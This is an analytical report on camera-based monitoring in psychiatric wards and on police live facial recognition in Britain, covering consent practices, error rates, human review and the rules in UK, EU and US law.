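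### Saving time and losing contact

The company's main argument for remote checks is that they let patients sleep. A nurse who has to check every 15 minutes that a patient is breathing may need a light or torch, and may wake the patient each time. A camera reading avoids this. Cozens also argued that staff who spend less time on routine checks have more time to talk to patients.

The inquiry's chair, Baroness Lampard, questioned whether the two can be separated, since a short conversation during a check may reveal that a patient is getting worse. When England's health safety investigators visited wards for their own inquiry, some staff said they valued the cameras as a safeguard when they were short of colleagues. Others feared that the cameras discouraged people from engaging with patients. Hart's case fits the second view, because staff did not use the time they saved to talk to her.

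Cozens agreed that the system may not work as intended on a ward without safe staffing and thorough training. This matters because those wards have the most reason to use it. On Elise's ward, saving a minute on each remote check would not have been enough, because the person responsible had less than a minute for each check.

The company says that it is up to the trusts to decide what counts as unsafe use. Cozens compared the company to a maker of blood pressure machines, which does not inspect wards to see how nurses use its machines. The comparison is partly fair, because a supplier does not know the patients. But the company sends trusts monthly reports on how each ward uses the system and how fast staff reset alerts, so it has information that the maker of an ordinary blood pressure machine lacks. It could tell a trust that staff on a ward were resetting most alerts within seconds, even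 if the trust had to find out why.

### Consent and distress

Hat Porter of Stop Oxevision told the inquiry that many patients found the system "intrusive, undignified, dehumanising and traumatising". Asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, Cozens answered, "Possibly, yes." She cited interim results from independent research in which the vast majority of patients felt as safe or safer with the system in use. That majority includes patients who noticed no difference, and patients who felt safe could still object to a camera by the bed.

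Turning the camera off does not necessarily reassure a patient, because the unit's infrared lamps stay on and can give off a faint red glow. A patient who has refused monitoring therefore has to trust the staff that the camera is off. This may be especially hard for someone whose illness includes a fear of being watched.

Trusts have had very different rules on consent. The table is based on the evidence that four of them gave to the Lampard Inquiry.

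| Trust | Bedrooms | Seclusion rooms |
|---|---|---|
| North East London | No consent needed at first; off unless the patient agreed or staff identified a need by late 2023; since withdrawn from most wards | Always on |
| Oxford Health | Off until the patient agrees, but staff may override a patient who lacks capacity if this is in their best interests | Consent sought, with exceptions |
| East London | Not installed | No standard process for seeking consent |
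| South London and Maudsley | Used only on a special ward for one patient, without seeking her consent | Consent not sought; use ended in 2022 |

The system was on by default in Essex until April 2025, when the trust changed its consent process after new national guidance. A spokesperson told the BBC that the trust always uses it with patients' consent and alongside clinical assessment. Stop Oxevision remained concerned about how staff obtain consent under the new process.

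East London argues that staff should not always have to ask for consent, because patients in seclusion are often too unwell or distressed for a meaningful conversation and delay could put them at risk. This argument is reasonable for brief monitoring in an emergency, but much weaker for a bedroom, where a patient may live for months and staff have time to ask again. Even then, a legally detained patient may feel unable to refuse. North East London's review found little evidence that its patients' consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion, although its rules by then required staff to ask for it.

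Asking every patient for consent also takes time. On the Malaysian stroke unit, where monitoring required written consent, only 4% of patients were monitored. The researchers attribute this mainly to rapid patient turnover, which made it hard for staff to approach everyone. Psychiatric patients usually stay longer, but if a trust adopts an opt-in rule without giving staff time for the conversation, few patients may be monitored or consent may be rushed.

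### Why one trust withdrew the cameras and another added more

North East London and Oxford Health made opposite decisions about camera monitoring in bedrooms within about a year of each other. In 2025 North East London asked for a review while considering a new four-year contract. The review cited the lack of evidence, doubts about consent, safety concerns, and concerns that the system further restricted vulnerable people and damaged their relationships with staff. It recommended removing Oxevision from every bedroom and phasing it out of seclusion rooms.

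The trust followed the advice on most wards but kept the system in seclusion rooms and in the rooms where police bring people in a mental health crisis. A second paper, in January 2026, recommended keeping it there, provided the trust supervised its use more closely. Entering one of these rooms to take a pulse by hand can be dangerous for staff and frightening for the patient, so a camera may provide a check that would otherwise not happen, whereas in a bedroom it more often replaces a visit that staff could make safely.

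Oxford Health began piloting the system in six rooms in 2017. The trust had to suspend testing twice, once stopping all use until the supplier answered questions about governance and security. Its report on the pilot called for more openness from the supplier. The trust still added seven wards in 2022 and more from 2024. An eating disorder ward is due to get the system in June 2026, which would bring the total to 25 of the trust's 26 mental health wards.

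The trusts differed partly because they asked different questions. Oxford Health's analysis of benefits, which its project board accepted in July 2024, drew on feedback from staff and patients and found it generally positive. North East London asked whether the system had achieved its aims and whether patients had freely agreed to it. Oxford had also required consent for using the system in bedrooms from the start, which removes one of the strongest objections, at least for patients who are able to decide. Neither trust had good evidence that the cameras reduced harm on its own wards.

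Campaigners want a national decision on Oxevision. Stop Oxevision asked for a halt to new installations until an independent review was complete. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, calls for an immediate end to the system's use in all settings in *the Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech*. The inquiry held further hearings on the system in July 2026, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), and planned to hear closing submissions from the end of November. The company is developing a new version with a smaller camera unit and alerts that staff can adjust for each patient instead of for a whole ward.

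Oxford Health was well placed to measure the cameras' effect on safety because it installed them in stages over more than eight years, and for most of that time it had similar wards with and without them. But its analysis was limited in scope, and it had lost access to clinical computer systems that it needed to report outcomes properly. Nearly every ward now has cameras, so few wards without them are left for comparison.

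## How much error is acceptable: the arguments and the rules

Police forces and hospitals justify imperfect video analysis systems with much the same argument. It has four premises:

1. At the threshold in use, the system rarely makes an error.
2. A person checks each alert before anyone acts on it.
3. An error that a person has checked costs little.
4. The benefit is large, and milder methods would not achieve it.

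If all four premises are true, a few errors may be acceptable. Opponents dispute each premise. Some also argue that even a system that made no errors could be wrong to use, because it films or identifies people without their consent.

### Rare errors and human checks

The best evidence that errors can be rare comes from the Metropolitan Police. According to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, tests by the National Physical Laboratory suggested about one false alert per 6,000 faces at a threshold of 0.6. The rate calculated from the force's 2026 log is about one per 270,000, and more than 99% of its alerts were correct.

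That record comes from one force's live system. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee police forces in England and Wales, were much less reassured by the Cognitec software used to search custody photographs. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) wrote that police had used it "without adequate safeguards", and that the absence of known harm to any individual was "more by luck than design". They want such systems independently assessed before police use them.

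Police can also change the threshold they use. Police chiefs raised it for custody searches to reduce bias, then reversed the decision a month later. A claim about the error rate can therefore become false even if the software stays the same. Falls on hospital wards are so rare that most of a detector's alerts may be false even if its false positive rate is tiny.

Supporters answer that a person will catch the errors. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, stresses "a real police officer making the final decision" in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London who opposes bans, wants a stricter check for database searches. Gikay's *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) proposes that at least two officers verify each match and that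 police verify it further before treating anyone as a suspect.

A second officer helps most when the two make different mistakes. In the earlier example, a reviewer rejected 70% of false alerts and 10% of correct ones. If two such reviewers worked independently and both had to accept a match, 9% of false alerts would get through instead of 30%, but the share of correct alerts getting through would also fall, from 90% to 81%. Two officers who compare the same pair of photographs will often make the same mistake, so the actual reduction in false alerts would be smaller.

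Big Brother Watch's (2026) response to the government's consultation on facial recognition describes an error that a trained reviewer failed to stop. In 2024, staff at a Home Bargains store wrongly accused a teenager of theft, searched her bag and told her to leave. She was also banned from other stores across the country. Facewatch, which supplied the system, later admitted that both its software and a human super-recogniser were at fault.

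### What a checked error costs

The Metropolitan Police says its stops after false alerts in 2024–2025 each took less than five minutes. Lindsey Chiswick, the force's director in charge of facial recognition, says everyone else is "allowed to go peacefully on their way". If a system keeps officers from stopping people on a vague description, it could reduce the number of innocent people they stop. Testing this would require counting both the stops that follow false alerts and those based on vague descriptions.

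According to the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson with a picture of his brother, and he says the experience left him distressed, angry and afraid of another mistaken match. His fear is reasonable, because he will still look like his brother the next time he passes a camera.

Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that Thompson's brother was on the watchlist because he was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers looking for the suspect therefore stopped his alleged victim. Most false alerts will not be this unfortunate, but an average of a few minutes per stop can hide such cases.

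Correct alerts can also have drawbacks. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules, according to the Home Office. The other 79 were not arrested on these grounds. The Home Office regards the operation as useful supervision of offenders, and it may have been, but all 86 stops would count as successes in a precision figure whether or not they were useful.

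On a ward, a false alert usually takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, but a hospital that counts only those minutes will leave out the harm from alarm fatigue and false reassurance.

### Benefits and milder methods

Supporters have considerable evidence of benefit. During a six-month trial in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The Home Office says overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

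The arrests are better evidence than the fall in crime. Crime may also have fallen in similar areas without cameras, and comparing Croydon with itself a year earlier can't rule this out. Police may also have put more officers on the street to respond to alerts, and those officers could have deterred crime themselves.

Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, argues that policing will fail if it can't keep up with criminals' use of technology (Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026)). Gikay argues that a ban would have prevented police from learning how to use the technology safely and left no operational evidence on which to base good rules. Gikay's argument is a strong objection to a permanent ban, but it does little to justify deployments that don't measure misses or compare outcomes, since those add little evidence.

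Under the College of Policing's national guidance, forces should use live facial recognition only when less intrusive methods would not achieve the same results (*Live facial recognition technology guidance published*). Big Brother Watch argues that when police know whom they want and where those people will be, officers could carry their photographs or bring a super-recogniser. That may work for ten suspects, but an officer could not carry photographs of 17,000. Live facial recognition is therefore hardest to compare with less intrusive methods when watchlists are large, which is also when police have the weakest case that they are looking for specific people.

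The Metropolitan Police could test the benefit properly. It divides London into hexagons and uses crime data to decide which qualify as hotspots. It could randomly choose some hotspots for cameras, send the same number of officers to other hotspots without cameras, and compare arrests and crime between the two groups.

The same gap exists on wards. The maker of Oxevision says that its system reduces harm and lets patients sleep, while the patient campaign group Stop Oxevision disputes the evidence that it improves safety. More night staff or a simple bed sensor may be less intrusive alternatives for some patients. A trust would have to compare the camera with those alternatives as well as with leaving the ward unchanged.

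### Objections that do not depend on accuracy

A rough calculation helps to separate the dispute about errors from the dispute about surveillance:

net benefit = (correct alerts × value of each) − (false alerts × cost of each) − (people scanned × cost of each scan)

The Metropolitan Police's 2026 log has about 2,860 probably correct alerts, 17 confirmed false ones and 4.6 million scanned faces. If being scanned is harmless, the harms outweigh the benefits only if a false alert does more than about 170 times as much harm as a correct one does good. But the force scans about 1,600 faces for each correct alert, so if each scan does even 1/1,600 as much harm as a correct alert does good, the benefit disappears. At this error rate, the case for or against live facial recognition therefore depends much more on whether scanning people is itself harmful than on false alerts.

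Chiswick answers that police do not stop people who do not match and that the system deletes their data at once. Big Brother Watch holds that people should not have to identify themselves to police unless police suspect them of an offence, and that indiscriminate mass surveillance "can never be a proportionate interference with human rights". On this view, more arrests cannot make up for checking people who have done nothing suspicious.

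Scanning may also keep people away from protests and other public events. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, avoids those where police use the cameras, according to Page. If many people did the same, even a system that made no errors could weaken the freedom to protest. One campaigner's behaviour is little evidence of how common this is. To find out, researchers would need to compare attendance with and without the cameras, or ask people who stayed away.

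The objection is stronger still for the mobile app, because an officer chooses whom to scan. Big Brother Watch complains that the Metropolitan Police's trial of the app allows scans without consent. In South Wales, officers were almost four times as likely to scan non-white people as white people, according to the group's consultation response. Better software would not change that figure, because it reflects officers' choices.

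Both sides can draw some support from public opinion. Gikay reports that in a government survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, 88–89% found live facial recognition acceptable for tackling terrorism and murder, but only 56% for antisocial behaviour. These majorities can't consent on behalf of people who object. Gikay proposes that minor offences should not normally justify using the technology, which would also reduce the number of false stops.

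### An error-free camera in a street and in a bedroom

Suppose a police camera on a high street never makes an error. It recognises everyone on the watchlist, raises no false alerts and immediately deletes all other faces. Nobody has an experience like Thompson's, and there are no false matches to affect some ethnic groups more than others.

Even if the software made no errors, people could still object to who is on the watchlist, where the camera is and what police do after a correct alert. Perfect accuracy might make these objections more important. At present, a longer watchlist produces more false alerts, which gives police a reason to keep it short. Error-free software would remove that reason, and police could add everyone with an unpaid fine without causing any false matches.

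An officer on the same corner as the camera who had memorised 17,000 wanted faces would also check everyone who passed, and few people would mind. Neither the officer nor the camera learns the name of a passer-by who is not on the list, so calling the scan an identity check overstates what happens. These points weaken Big Brother Watch's argument against a single camera with a limited watchlist.

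But police can't put such an officer on every corner, and they can install many cameras. The government's consultation also asked when police should be allowed to search passport and immigration photographs. A camera connected to those databases could name most of the people who passed it, and a network of such cameras could record their movements. The objection becomes stronger with more cameras and a larger database, even if the cameras make no mistakes.

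Now suppose a camera in a patient's bedroom detects every fall and every pause in breathing, and never raises a false alarm. It intrudes much more than the street camera, because it films her in bed and she may be legally unable to leave the ward. But she also receives most of the benefit, and staff can ask her whether she wants the camera, which would have been impossible with everyone who passed the cameras in Wood Green.

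If a patient understands the system, agrees freely and can change her mind, there is little basis for objecting that it films her without consent. If she understands the risks and refuses, she gives up more protection when the camera is more accurate, but she still has not consented. A patient who is too ill to decide is a harder case. Perfect accuracy would strengthen the argument that monitoring is in her best interests, but staff would still have to consider whether regular visits would protect her just as well.

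Even a perfectly accurate system would give nurses less reason to go in and talk to a patient, because they would already know she was breathing. They could also still leave a correct alert unanswered, as staff did on Morgan-Rose Hart's ward.

Consent can therefore provide most of the justification for monitoring in the bedroom, at least for patients who are able to give it. Police can't rely on consent in the street, so they need permission from a law that limits where they use the cameras and whom they look for.

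### What present rules require

Some rules limit errors, while others require tests, human checks or reports of harm. The table compares four of them. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, but these do not apply yet.

| Rule | Limit on errors | Test | Human check | Duty to report errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College of Policing guidance | Guide figure of 1 false alert per 1,000 people | Police staff on a Blue Watchlist | An officer decides whether to approach | To a senior officer in the same force |
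| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No fixed figure; the supplier states the accuracy | Assessment before sale | Two people for remote identification | Serious incidents |
| Virginia's 2022 law on police use | At least 98% true positives | NIST's | A match can't support a warrant | Yearly statistics on searches |
| US medical device rules | No general figure | The supplier's evidence before sale | Depends on the cleared use | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |

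The one-in-1,000 figure comes from the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), which applies it "in most scenarios" and leaves the senior officer responsible for the system to decide how many false alerts are acceptable. The limit is very loose for a system that scans many faces. The Metropolitan Police could have raised about 4,600 false alerts from the 4.6 million faces in its 2026 log without exceeding it. That is about 270 times the confirmed number of false alerts, and it would have made more than 60% of all alerts wrong.

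The College also asks forces to record the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises, but sets no minimum. It warns them not to focus too much on raising this share, because that could produce more false alerts than staff can manage. Without a minimum, a force could meet the guide figure by setting the threshold so high that the system missed most people on the watchlist. Publishing both rates would reveal this.

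### British courts and the planned law

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police use of facial recognition in Britain. Police rely on their general powers and on human rights, data protection and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use was unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where.

The Metropolitan Police has since defined both more closely. Its 2024 policy lists who may be put on a watchlist and allows deployments at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. To choose the hotspots, the force ranks the hexagons on its grid by three years of crime data and selects the top 25% in each command area, according to Page. Even a fairly safe area will therefore have hotspots, so the ranking limits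 where police can use the cameras more than how often.

On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed Thompson and Carlo's challenge, ruling that the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, and the court did not judge whether facial recognition is a good policing tool. Page notes that the court also declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the question "speculation". Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

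The ruling supports the police's view that they can lawfully use live facial recognition under clear rules. It does not set an acceptable error rate or establish that 173 arrests justify scanning 470,000 people. The court also considered only the policy that the force adopted more than six months after officers stopped Thompson.

In November 2026 the government announced plans for a specific law, after a consultation that closed in February. According to the Home Office, the law would allow police to use facial recognition only when they had intelligence that wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog would oversee them and could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. All such technology would need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework will cover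 other public bodies as well as police.

The announcement sets no limit on errors, so a lot will depend on the tests. Testing only for bias would not be enough, because a system can be equally inaccurate for everyone. The rules will also have to specify how many people a test must include. For example, the National Physical Laboratory judged Corsight equitable at a threshold that produced too few false alerts to reveal even a large difference between groups.

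William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but says it lacks detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what tests of necessity and proportionality will look like, who will decide whether a technology works well enough, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. He wrote this on 17 November, when the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. In his earlier *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation*, he argued that self-regulation and voluntary standards can't be relied on to protect human rights.

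Respondents to the consultation disagree about how strict the law should be. Big Brother Watch wants it to prohibit live facial recognition, or at least to match the EU's restrictions. The civil liberties group Liberty, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, wants a short list of permitted purposes and independent authorisation. Gikay would keep internal approval by a senior officer for most deployments, but require independent approval when police want to use the technology for minor offences. In *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, supports police use if it is lawful, proportionate, transparent and properly safeguarded.

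Police are expanding their use of facial recognition in the meantime. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans, and the Metropolitan Police plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. By the time Parliament votes, a strict law would mean removing equipment that forces already use every day, which is politically harder than refusing permission in advance.

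Shops would get a separate code, but its enforcement may matter more than its wording. According to Big Brother Watch, the ICO concluded in 2023 that Facewatch's policies had broken data protection law but took no further regulatory action. Gikay argues that a 2025 law has since given shops a firmer legal basis for using facial recognition by recognising the detection of crime as a legitimate interest.

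### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats the most intrusive uses as wrong in themselves. Since February 2025 it has banned police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The ban does not depend on accuracy, so it would apply even to a street camera that made no errors.

A member state may make exceptions to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to respond to imminent threats to life or terrorist threats, and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Police then normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Many of London's deployments would probably not qualify, because the watchlist has thousands of people on it and the reason for the deployment is a crime hotspot.

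Retrospective searches are allowed but count as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to test them, state their accuracy and report serious incidents. At least two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, if EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control, which include several of the uses in which a false match can do the most harm.

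The EU has also postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as remote identification, 16 months later than first planned. For AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. By October 2026 only one standard was ready, on suppliers' quality management. Until the others appear, suppliers have no agreed European method for showing that a system is accurate enough.

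The Act's ban on real-time identification also does not cover systems that identify no one, such as the French software that looks for abandoned bags and crowd movements, or a hospital camera that recognises a fall but not the patient. Facial recognition in shops is mainly a matter for data protection law, under which Spain's regulator fined a supermarket chain €2.52 million in 2021.

### American rules on corroboration

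The United States has no general federal law on police use of facial recognition, so the rules vary by state and city. Virginia's law is unusual in setting a numerical accuracy standard. The software must have found the right person at least 98% of the time in a relevant NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. This standard limits only how often the software misses someone who is in the database. A search with no minimum similarity score can meet it and still return the wrong person every time the right one is not in the database, which is the error behind most of the known wrongful arrests.

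Virginia deals with false matches by forbidding police to use a match as grounds for an arrest or search warrant, though they can still use it as a lead. Washington State and Maryland let police use a match as part of the grounds for an arrest but not as the only grounds, and Maryland requires additional evidence that police obtained independently.

Such rules work only if a line-up built around the software's candidate does not count as "independent" evidence. The warrant application in Robert Dillon's case contained both a match and a witness's identification, so it might have satisfied a rule that only required a second piece of evidence. Under Detroit's 2024 legal settlement, police who have a match, or a match followed by a line-up, may not arrest the person without other evidence linking them to the crime.

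Corroboration rules can prevent wrongful arrests even when the software misidentifies someone, and they would have prevented several of the known cases. But unless police tell judges and defendants that they used the software, nobody can check whether they followed the rules. The Osorio ruling may encourage disclosure because it allows a lawsuit over what a detective left out. Unlike a duty to report errors, though, it depends on someone suing after a wrongful arrest.

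### Rules for cameras on wards

Regulators judge a medical device by what its supplier says it is for. The FDA clears each pulse camera for particular patients and conditions, and sets no single error limit for all such cameras. Manufacturers must later report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, and American hospitals have reporting duties too. British manufacturers must report serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator.

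These duties are stronger than any that apply to police software in Britain, but they work only if someone connects the harm with the device. If a nurse misses a deteriorating patient because the system gave no alert, an investigation may record only a failure of observation. Two of the ward monitoring systems in the CQC review fell outside these rules because their uses did not require registration as medical devices, although a missed alert about a patient's location can be as dangerous as a wrong pulse reading.

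NHS England's principles for digital technology on mental health wards, published in February 2025, cover questions that accuracy can't settle. Under the principles, trusts should seek patients' informed consent, justify monitoring by each patient's needs instead of applying it to a whole ward, and avoid using technology to replace contact with staff. Essex changed its consent process after the principles were published.

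The principles set no limit on missed or false alerts. They are guidance, so their effect depends on how trusts apply them and whether inspectors check. A trust could get every patient's signature and still not know whether anyone went to the room after the last bathroom alert.
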